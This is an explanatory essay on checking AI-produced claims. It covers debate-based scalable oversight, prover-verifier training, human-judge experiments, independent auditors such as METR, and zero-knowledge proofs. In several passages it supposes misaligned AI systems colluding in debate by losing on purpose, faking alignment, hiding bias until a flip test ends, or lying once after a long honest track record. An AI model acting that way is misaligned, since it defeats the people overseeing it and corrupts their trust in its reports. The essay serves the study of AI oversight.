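A single announcement can mix claims that are easy to check with claims that are not. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* reported the first result from the company's new biology lab. Researchers first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of a gene-editing technique, as an odd pattern of repeated DNA in bacteria. The new system comes from viruses that infect bacteria, and it has a similar-looking pattern next to the gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA.

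*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic asked Claude to look for new systems of this type in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. Over 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, AI agents recovered about 200,000 enzyme clusters and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent, reading raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye."

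The pattern is the easiest part to check. A biologist can look up the viral sequences and count the repeats in each array, which range from 3 to 21. A biologist can also check the claim that the virus copies these repeats into RNA, since that claim rests partly on published data from an infection experiment. In that data, RNAs copied from the repeats made up as much as 8 percent of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection.

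Nobody could look up what the system does. In Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues had not shown that the enzyme was active, and they did not know what the system does for the virus. Some biologists thought the system's function was the part that mattered. One wrote in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

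Checking some AI results takes laboratory work, which AI has not sped up nearly as much as searching. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reported that Claude models had designed small proteins in a 48-hour session, while physical tests of such designs still take weeks. Faster searching can therefore make checking the slower step, even where it used to be the faster one. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most recent AI discoveries have come in fields where verification is relatively fast, such as mathematics, so those discoveries are a poor guide to how easily people could check AI's answers in other fields.

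Calling a finding novel means claiming that no one found it earlier. One earlier paper would refute that claim, but a literature search cannot find what people know and have not published. Anthropic said it knew of no earlier published work on the system, though it acknowledged that others had already identified the enzyme itself. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same enzymes since 2022 and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had nicknamed them "jumbotrons," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which collects statements from both sides. Both accounts can be true if "novel" means new to the published literature.

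Claude's share of the credit is even harder to check. Anthropic wrote that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists," while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely." The technical report distinguishes a search that ran without human intervention from a later analysis that the human authors directed. Its evidence for Claude's role includes session transcripts, which can show what an agent wrote but not where the idea to look there came from.

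Mestre's team had shared unpublished work with Claude, and Mestre wondered whether Anthropic had trained later models on it. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. Outsiders cannot check either denial because the relevant records are private. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* reports that Mestre decided to stop using Claude anyway. An independent auditor who could inspect the training data and the company's access records could test both statements, but the public would then be relying on the auditor.

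## The case for people checking small steps while AI systems check the rest

Christiano argued that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. If so, people need not search for flaws themselves. Some researchers would have AI systems do the searching and ask people to judge only the step the search identifies. They work in scalable oversight, which covers methods that let people supervise AI work they could not judge unaided.

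According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, some computations that are short for an AI system would, if broken into steps a person can judge, have more steps than the AI could write out. Instead of reading every step, people would see one path through the work, ending in a step they understand.

### Finding one wrong step in 1,000

Suppose the panel has run its test script on 1,000 programming tasks. It asks two AI systems to go through the logs in order and count the model's false reports. System A counts 212 and system B counts 187. The panel doesn't have time to read all the logs, so it asks both systems for their running totals at chosen points.

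Both systems give the same total after task 500, so they must disagree somewhere between tasks 501 and 1,000. Their totals differ after task 750, which narrows the search to tasks 501 to 750. Each question halves the remaining range, and since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, ten questions are enough to reach a single task. Suppose it is task 667. Both systems had counted 141 false reports by the end of task 666, but after task 667 A's total is 142 and B's is still 141. A person opens the log for that task and checks whether the model's report was false. With a million tasks, the panel would need 20 questions and would still open only one log.

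If B counted honestly, all of B's totals are right, including the 141 that A agreed with, so the error at task 667 must be A's. The panel can then accept B's count without looking for A's other errors. But this works only if at least one system is honest and able to count correctly. If neither is, the log still shows which system is wrong about task 667, but the winner may be wrong about other tasks.

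Computer scientists developed this method for customers who rent computing power from servers they do not trust. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) guarantees the customer the right answer if at least one server is honest, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length. *SafeComp* (2020) describes a similar game in TrueBit, where a program on a blockchain acts as the referee. *Verde* (2025) adapts the method to machine learning, using a software library that ensures honest machines get identical results, because otherwise two honest parties could dispute each other's answers.

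### Splitting a question until a person can judge it

Decomposition extends the idea to questions that are not computations. An AI system breaks a claim into subclaims that together imply it, then breaks those down further until a person can judge each piece. The method assumes that the pieces imply the claim and that people judge the smallest ones correctly. If each claim splits into ten subclaims, six levels of splitting produce a million pieces at the bottom, so someone has to choose which branch to follow.

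In debate, an opposing AI system helps choose which steps a person checks. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements and a person then decide which gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train the systems by having them play against each other. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal assumes that lies are harder to defend than to refute.

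*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI system submits a large change to a program, and another objects that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, which calls a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The two systems have now narrowed their dispute to an anchor, the version number. A person can look it up and settle the dispute without understanding the rest of the change.

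In theory, debate can settle more questions than written proofs can, because an honest debater has to answer only the objections its opponent raises, while a written proof has to answer every possible objection in advance. If both debaters had unlimited computing power, a judge with modest computing power could decide every problem in a class called PSPACE, which contains both NP and co-NP. Two systems could then debate even the claim that no prompt makes the panel's model misreport, with one asserting it and the other trying to produce such a prompt. The opponent's failure to find one is good evidence for the claim only if the opponent was able to search for one and actually did.

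A judge may also need to read very little. In one version of debate, one side writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a single error. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a computation of *m* elementary operations, the judge needs to read only log₂ *m* + 3 bits. The logarithm is the length of the pointer, and the other three bits are the disputed result and its two inputs. For a million operations, this is about 23 bits. The proof assumes that the debaters are all-powerful, so the opponent always finds an error if there is one.

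### Training a model to give checkable answers

Prover-verifier training is meant to make a model's answers easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes a game between a prover, a model that writes solutions, and a verifier, a model that estimates how likely each solution is to be correct. The prover gets the highest reward for convincing the verifier of correct solutions in its helpful role, and of incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. As the verifier gets better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, the helpful prover has to write in a way that the sneaky one cannot imitate.

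Developers need to know the right answers during training, and the sneaky prover must be about as good at deceiving as any system people will face later. A solution a verifier model can check may still be unclear to a person. The paper acknowledges that its definition of checkability may not cover everything people want from a legible answer.

Training a model to be clear can also make it less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and a second translate the solution into a checkable form without changing the answer. The translation may not match how the first model reached its answer, but that matters little for anchoring if people can confirm each step.

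### Flaws that neither side can find

The system that counted correctly can find the wrong step by comparing the other count with its own. Someone refuting an argument for a false conclusion usually has no correct version to compare it with, so they may be sure that the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to say where the argument fails.

When researchers tested debate with people in both roles, they ran into what Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater splits a false claim into many plausible subclaims. At least one must be false, but neither side knows which.

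They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a larger number of the same kind as the one Weis factored. Fast tests show that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can pick some number X and argue that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but would have to find a factor to say which. The dishonest debater can respond to the honest proof in the same way, by insisting that one of its steps must be wrong without saying which.

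Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, who might see that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They were more worried by their debates about physics problems, including one about icebergs and one about a train on a circular track. The honest arguments were also long. Two of them had around 30 parts with less than half of each written out, and judges often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single part to favour the honest side. If each of 30 independent parts is 99 percent likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 percent.

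Checking steps at random helps little. If one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks ten has a 1 percent chance of finding it. Otherwise, the judge sees ten sound steps, just as in an honest argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws. They expected many important decisions to rest on arguments that are neither. Experts often know things from long experience that they cannot break down into steps a layperson could check.

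### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 proposal by Brown-Cohen and colleagues is a reply to this problem. The opponent no longer has to find the flaw, only to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true. A round works as follows:

1. The prover breaks its answer into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each one.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
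4. The two continue with that subclaim until only a piece that a person can judge is left.

The prover earns points for correctly challenging an estimate, and it earns more the further off the estimate was. Suppose it has split a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true and still be certain that the original claim is false, because it can be sure that one of the ten is wrong. The prover has to challenge one of these estimates, but the subclaim it picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover splits that subclaim the same way, the error in the next round is about 1 percentage point. A prover that cannot locate its own flaws therefore gains almost nothing by hiding them.

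Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover can win if it can answer its own subclaims and its argument is stable. They also proved that for any dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average winnings low without needing much more computing power. If training reaches a suitable equilibrium, where neither side can gain much by changing its strategy, the prover answers nearly all questions correctly. These results hold on average over many questions, so the prover can still be wrong about a particular one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the person judges the last round correctly. The estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round.

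In a stable argument, small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most *ρε* of changing. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority. If a random quarter were wrong, each supporting study would have a one in four chance of being wrong and the conclusion would certainly change, so *ρ* is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, one wrong study is enough to change the conclusion, and *ρ* is 50.

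The method rejects arguments that are too unstable, including correct ones, because it cannot distinguish the correct ones from false ones. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which undermined its main theorem. Three of the present authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplified the method for the same class of problems. The opponent can either win by showing that the prover's argument is too sensitive to small errors, or choose a subclaim to dispute. Suppose the prover says that two-thirds of the published papers support a claim, when at most half do. At least a quarter of the papers it listed as supporting the claim don't support it, so one random check has at least a 25 percent chance of finding a false listing. Ten checks have at least about a 94 percent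 chance. If the prover instead claimed a majority by listing 50 papers out of 99, a single false listing would be enough to make the claim wrong, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it.

This version works for each individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no method that uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers can do substantially better. Delicate arguments therefore still take a lot of human judgement to check. If the panel's conclusion needs all 40 of its claims to be true, its *ρ* is 40. The panel would do better to rely on several lines of evidence, so that the conclusion still holds if some claims are wrong.

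### What happened with human judges

These proofs assume that a person judges the last step correctly, and experiments have tested how well people judge whole debates. In early experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, and debate helped. The benefit was less clear when judges had the same information as the debaters, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that in this case debate did not significantly beat asking a weak AI judge the question directly.

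*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. Sixty-eight people, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones, judged whether specific claims were true. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and participants could ask questions. In another 448, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while accuracy with a single copy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent.

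A single adviser did the most harm when it was wrong and the judge started out right. About half of those judges switched to the wrong answer. Among judges with mainstream views, debate did better than the single adviser by 15 percentage points. Among sceptics, its lead was about 5 points, which could be due to chance.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half of them began with a false belief about the general topic. In the basic version, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing, so participants were still wrong about two times in five after reading a debate.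 A single adviser again failed to help, with accuracy going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The best result came from combining participants' separate judgements and giving confident participants more weight, which raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting participants discuss the debate afterwards brought no further improvement.

In both experiments, the single adviser was deliberately wrong about half the time. A real chatbot argues for its best answer and is usually right, so it is much harder to outperform. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied that situation with 106 freelancers, most of whom lacked expertise in the subjects. The freelancers answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question and knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not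 all of the time." They then researched each question online for about 20 minutes, and half of them also received research guidance from GPT-4.

The guided group got 73 percent right and the other group 74 percent. The model's own answers were right 75 percent of the time, so accepting all of them would have worked slightly better than hours of research. Research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Many who found no evidence against an answer took that as a sign that the model was right. The guidance was also poor. For the questions the model got wrong, experts thought that only 39 percent of the suggestions in the guidance would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

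In a smaller test with 192 people and an older model, one-round debates also failed to beat the model alone. Neither test covered debates with several rounds. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which a scalable oversight method with human judges had beaten a leading model that argued for its own preferred answer. But deferring to a model works only while the model is honest, because people who had learned to defer would also accept a lie.

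Persuasive style can also sway the people judging a debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. They rewrote one side's speeches to be more persuasive without making its case more correct, sometimes for the side with the right suspect and sometimes for the other. The rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards that side. The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates. Speaking order had a larger effect, with judges right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second.

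The same experiment offers some support for anchoring. Among judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. People who reason well may be more likely to look at such evidence, so telling everyone to do so might help less than this gap suggests. In most of these experiments, people judged a whole exchange, whereas under the theory they would judge one small step. The results are therefore better evidence of how easily people are persuaded than of how well they would check a log or a version number.

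### What happens when both systems are wrong

Scalable oversight is meant to help people judge AI systems, but its methods depend on AI systems too. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a procedure in which a referee checks a computation only if the two parties report different final results. If systems A and B both overlook the same kind of false report, they might both count 187, and the panel would open no logs. Systems from different companies often share such errors, so this could easily happen by accident.

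Debate partly addresses this problem by assigning the systems opposite sides, so that one has to argue against the answer both would otherwise give. But a system cannot point out a flaw it has not detected. It would have to object to something else, and the judge might conclude that the argument had survived a serious challenge.

Two misaligned systems could also collude. If both wanted to hide the same fact, the one playing the critic could raise minor objections and lose on purpose. Developers can penalize losing during training, but that might not stop a system that cared more about keeping the secret than about winning. In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues, the two debaters were copies of the same model following instructions to disagree, so the results are weak evidence about how copies with a reason to cooperate would behave.

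AI systems would have to judge most of the steps that people never see, and adding more AI judges may not help much. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best single judge was right 89.55 percent of the time and the best of ten three-judge juries 89.61 percent, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. Carro and colleagues found that discussion among judges could even favour wrong answers. On panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up 16.5 percent of their correct answers but corrected only 8.6 percent of their wrong ones. On panels that mixed models, they gave up 11.1 percent and corrected 27.8 percent. The judges on mixed panels also had different invented backgrounds, so the mix of models may not fully explain the improvement.

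*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that models trained through debate were less likely to exploit their AI judge's mistakes than models trained with ordinary AI feedback. The judge had instructions to ignore persuasive language and to reject solutions that relied on advanced results without proving them. Oversight may still get harder as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games in which debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

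Debate therefore reduces the circularity problem but does not remove it. Instead of trusting one particular AI system, a person has to trust that at least one of the two debaters would find and expose a false claim. *Refereed Learning* (2025) uses two competing AI systems to judge the quality of a third, which is close to what the panel wants to do. It also has to assume that one of the two is honest.

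Choosing the critic carefully would make that assumption safer. *Verde* calls for a wide range of parties that are unlikely to collude or to fail for the same reason, such as using the same data centre. The panel could take its critic from a rival developer, or publish its argument in small steps and let anyone object. If a human expert found a flaw, that would settle the matter even if no AI system were honest. But if nobody objected, the panel would not know whether the argument was sound or its flaws were too well hidden for a person to find.

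## The case for relying on institutions, track records and rival systems

Most people who hear about the panel's report will not open its documents, rerun its script or judge a debate about it. They will decide whether to believe it based on who wrote it and who has vouched for it. If the public will end up trusting somebody anyway, anchoring can look like a distraction, and it might be better to work on making the people and systems the public trusts more reliable.

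### Believing what other people have checked

Hardwig (1985) gives the classic defence of such trust in *Epistemic Dependence*. He argues that someone can have good reasons to believe a claim without having any evidence for it, as long as they have good reasons to believe that someone else has the evidence. Hardwig himself, for example, believed that smoking causes lung cancer without having the evidence.

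A layperson may lack the training to do an expert's research, to judge its quality, or even to understand it. Hardwig thought the layperson could still rationally believe the expert's conclusion. Otherwise, he argued, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team then searched more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind it wanted. A physicist working alone would have finished long after the result was obsolete. Many of the paper's authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in it.

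Someone who doubts a doctor can ask other doctors, but this only lengthens the chain of trust, since they now rely on the other doctors' opinion of the first. Hardwig concluded that people who insist on thinking for themselves about everything end up with cruder beliefs than people who defer to experts.

But however many people defer to each other, someone at the end of the chain must have read the evidence, in this case the panel's documents. If everyone assumes that someone else has read them, perhaps nobody has. Finnveden's version of anchoring already allows for this division of labour, because it lets people accept an argument when someone else has checked parts of it.

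Hardwig also argued that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert if they suspect the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter less among experts, who can test each other's arguments directly. They are also the main reasons to doubt an AI system that might be misaligned, so Hardwig's argument supports trusting such a system only if something else removes these suspicions.

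### Keeping score

People often decide whether to trust a stranger by looking at their track record. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a browser tool that would keep a track record for every public figure and organisation. The tool would collect their past statements, pick out specific, dated claims, and sort these into statements of fact, predictions and promises. An AI system would check the statements of fact against primary sources, the predictions against later events, and the promises against later actions. Users would see a rating for each kind of claim and could look up how the tool reached it. They might learn, for example, that a chief executive is accurate about current products but regularly overpromises on future ones.

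Forethought thinks this is roughly feasible with existing technology and would cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars per person. Vague claims are a problem, and its best guess is that the tool should average over their plausible meanings. On controversial subjects, users could choose which sources to trust, though two users might then get opposite ratings for the same politician. People could also raise their scores by saying only safe, boring things or by deleting their mistakes, so the tool would have to track that too.

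Forethought proposes a different test for AI systems, the flip test, in which a tester asks the same question twice and changes only whose interests are at stake. In Shulman's example of someone who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, the tester could describe a rule first as a burden on OpenAI and then as a burden on Google. If ChatGPT is consistently harsher on the rule when it burdens OpenAI, it is biased towards its maker. The tester doesn't need to know whether the rule is good, so flip tests work even on questions that nobody can settle. However, they would miss a bias in favour of all AI companies, and a system that recognised the test could hide its bias by answering evenly until the test ended.

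Track records have a similar weakness. They keep people honest mainly because people need their reputations later. A newspaper that invents a source, for example, loses readers for years. A misaligned system that needed to deceive people only once would not have that incentive. If it told the truth 9,999 times and then lied about whether its successor was safe to release, its accuracy would still be 99.99 percent. The tool could give more weight to important answers, but this would help only if people eventually found out which of them were false.

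### Testing advisers on questions with known answers

Developers could also examine an AI adviser before anyone relies on it. Wentworth, among others, worries that people cannot train an AI system to do research they are unable to judge. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*, Clymer (2025) responds to this worry by proposing to grade how the system forms its beliefs, including how it responds to new evidence and whether it notices important uncertainties. Graders would avoid subjects on which they have strong opinions, so they might ask how student loan policies affect university enrolment, but not whether guns should be legal.

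Developers would train several advisers under slightly different conditions. The advisers would research and debate decisions such as whether to release a new model, then give a combined answer. Developers could test the method on held-back material from after 2020, to see whether the advisers forecast events better than people do and rediscover major research results. Clymer thinks developers should defer to advisers that reach better conclusions than people would, even if those advisers still make mistakes.

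All this relies on good habits carrying over from questions people can grade to questions they can't. In Clymer's example of how that could fail, an adviser works out whether abolishing the minimum wage is a good idea but then tells politicians whatever suits the ideology of the day, because its training rewarded reasoning that looked reasonable to people. Clymer also accepts that the method fails if the advisers are only pretending to be aligned, and that developers would have to rule this out by other means. The tests can therefore show that an honest adviser is competent, but they don't solve the circularity problem, which is about whether the adviser is honest.

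One critic argued in a comment on the post that an adviser could tell original research from work that people already know how to grade, unless developers withheld so much knowledge that the adviser was not much use. The critic added that an adviser that performs well on average could still make an occasional deliberate mistake. Clymer replied that groups of people have mixed motives too, and that governments and other institutions often correct themselves over time. The critic answered that people have long experience of how other people go wrong, but not of how AI does.

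Testers could make it harder for an adviser to pretend by using questions whose answers exist but are not public, such as the results of a finished experiment that nobody has written up. The adviser would have trouble telling these from open questions. There are few such questions, though, and none resembles a question about the distant future.

### Agreement between rivals

People tend to believe bad news more readily when it comes from their own side. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman imagined Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company, telling a conservative who is suspicious of vaccines that anti-vaccine views were disproportionately killing conservatives. A system biased towards that person's politics would probably not have given this answer unprompted, so the answer is stronger evidence coming from Grok than from a system built by political opponents.

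Shulman also expected trusted advisers to change politicians' incentives. A politician could use well-known AI advice as cover for an unpopular decision, and would look worse for ignoring advice that everyone knew to be the best available estimate.

Opposing groups could go further and each train their own system. If the systems reached the same conclusion, neither group's bias could easily explain it. But their agreement would be weaker evidence if both had learned the same mistakes from similar data. Suppose each system endorses 90 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones. One endorsement then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 9, and two independent endorsements multiply them by 81. Hossain and colleagues' figures for leading models imply that when one is wrong, another is also wrong about six times in ten. At that rate, both systems would endorse 86 percent of true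 claims and 6 percent of false ones, which multiplies the odds by only about 14.

Rivals may also share an interest. OpenAI and Musk's company compete for customers, but both would lose some if people concluded that AI systems were untrustworthy. A finding that a model is honest would be more informative if it came from a system trained by campaigners against AI, though they would probably have to build that system on a model from one of the companies they oppose.

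### Auditors who see what the public cannot

The case for trusting institutions is strongest when publishing the evidence would do harm or weaken a company's competitive advantage. Most people cannot check such evidence, so anchoring conclusions in it does not help them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) uses this argument to explain why the company gives outsiders deep access to its information. Some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators examine it and publish their conclusions. Anthropic wants them to have expertise and hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

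One of these evaluators is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In the autumn of 2026 it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

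METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times as fast or as high as 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A reader who had seen that evidence might therefore have disagreed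 with METR.

Outsiders could check only the public part of the evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models undermine that argument, but outsiders cannot test them. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but this is weak confirmation, since fast progress may worry regulators and also impress investors.

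METR's access let it find something no member of the public could have. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a public document in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but judged it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

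Auditors have track records too, and METR has been willing to disagree in public. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report on the same subject did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with problems such as its sample size and framing. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's work depends on good relations with companies, and that this made METR slower to contest redactions.

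Companies can also set the terms of an outside review or decline to take part. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their review, though it did neither. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, before the newer arrangements for access. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

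A second auditor with different interests would make it easier to trust the first. Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. Anthropic refused on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), while accepting that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied under the same title that keeping secrets from competitors does not require keeping them from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. The committee would act as Hardwig's C, judging for everyone else whether A really has the evidence.

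### The withheld cryptographic weaknesses

The next day, 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were mathematical and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had already told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They did not publish their methods, the names of the algorithms or the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders had even less to go on than the day before.

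Only researchers at the two companies and US officials had seen evidence. Another government's experts could add a second opinion, which would be worth more if they examined the methods themselves instead of relying on a US briefing.

Everyone else had to interpret official statements. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) describes two US notices from 2 December. In one, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In the other, the NSA and two other agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Both could be right if the danger is serious but not immediate. Bitcoin owners could not tell whether the announcement concerned them, because the companies did not say whether the flaws affected the elliptic-curve mathematics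 behind Bitcoin's signatures.

Both companies promised to move their own systems to newer, unaffected standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Outsiders can follow part of the move, because anyone who connects to a public server can see which encryption methods it offers. An expensive change of plan suggests that the companies believe their own findings, but it does not show that the findings are correct or that the two discoveries were separate.

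Eric Lu said almost nothing about how he factored RSA-260, but he published the factors, so anyone could confirm the result. The two companies may have had no harmless result to publish. If their methods can already break a real system, demonstrating this would have helped attackers find the weakness. If the methods only make an attack somewhat easier, there may be nothing to demonstrate yet.

### Proving a claim without revealing the evidence

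Cryptographers have a partial answer to this dilemma. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing why. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s.

The host with 100 guests and three tables can show how it works. Suppose a planner has found a seating that separates all the guests who dislike each other and wants to be paid before handing it over. The host wants to be sure first that the seating exists. They repeat the following steps many times:

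1. The planner shuffles the names of the three tables at random, so that everyone at the red table might now be at the blue one.
2. The planner writes each guest's table on a card and seals the cards in 100 envelopes, one per guest.
3. The host picks any two guests who dislike each other and opens their envelopes.
4. The host checks that the two cards name different tables.

If the planner has no valid seating, at least one pair of enemies must share a table in every round. With 500 pairs of enemies, the host has at least a 1 in 500 chance of catching the planner each round. After 5,000 rounds, a cheating planner's chance of going undetected is at most 0.998⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, and more rounds make it as small as the host likes.

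An honest planner reveals nothing about the seating. In each round, the host sees two different table names chosen at random, which the host could have made up alone. The planner reshuffles the names every round, so the host cannot work out the seating by combining rounds.

On a computer, encrypted commitments replace the envelopes, and a hash function can choose the pairs in place of the host. The planner can then publish the proof as a file that anyone can check. The method works for every problem in NP, because a computer can translate any of them into a seating problem of this kind.

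Security researchers have used zero-knowledge proofs to show that they can trigger a software flaw without revealing the input that does it. Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues built a tool called *Cheesecloth* (2023) and used it to prove this for flaws in older versions of real programs, including the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL. Those flaws were already public, so this was a demonstration. In March 2026, Google researchers used the technique on a new finding. They had designed a way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography with fewer resources, and they published a zero-knowledge proof that they had a circuit of the stated size while keeping it secret.

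The technique suits claims that have a certificate a program can check, such as an input that crashes a particular piece of software. It can only hide a certificate that already exists, so it cannot help with the claim that a model never deceives its users. The statement being proved must also be public. Anthropic and OpenAI could not have proved that a particular algorithm was weak without naming it, and its name may be what they most wanted to hide. Their proof would also have had to rely on cryptography that their discoveries had not broken.

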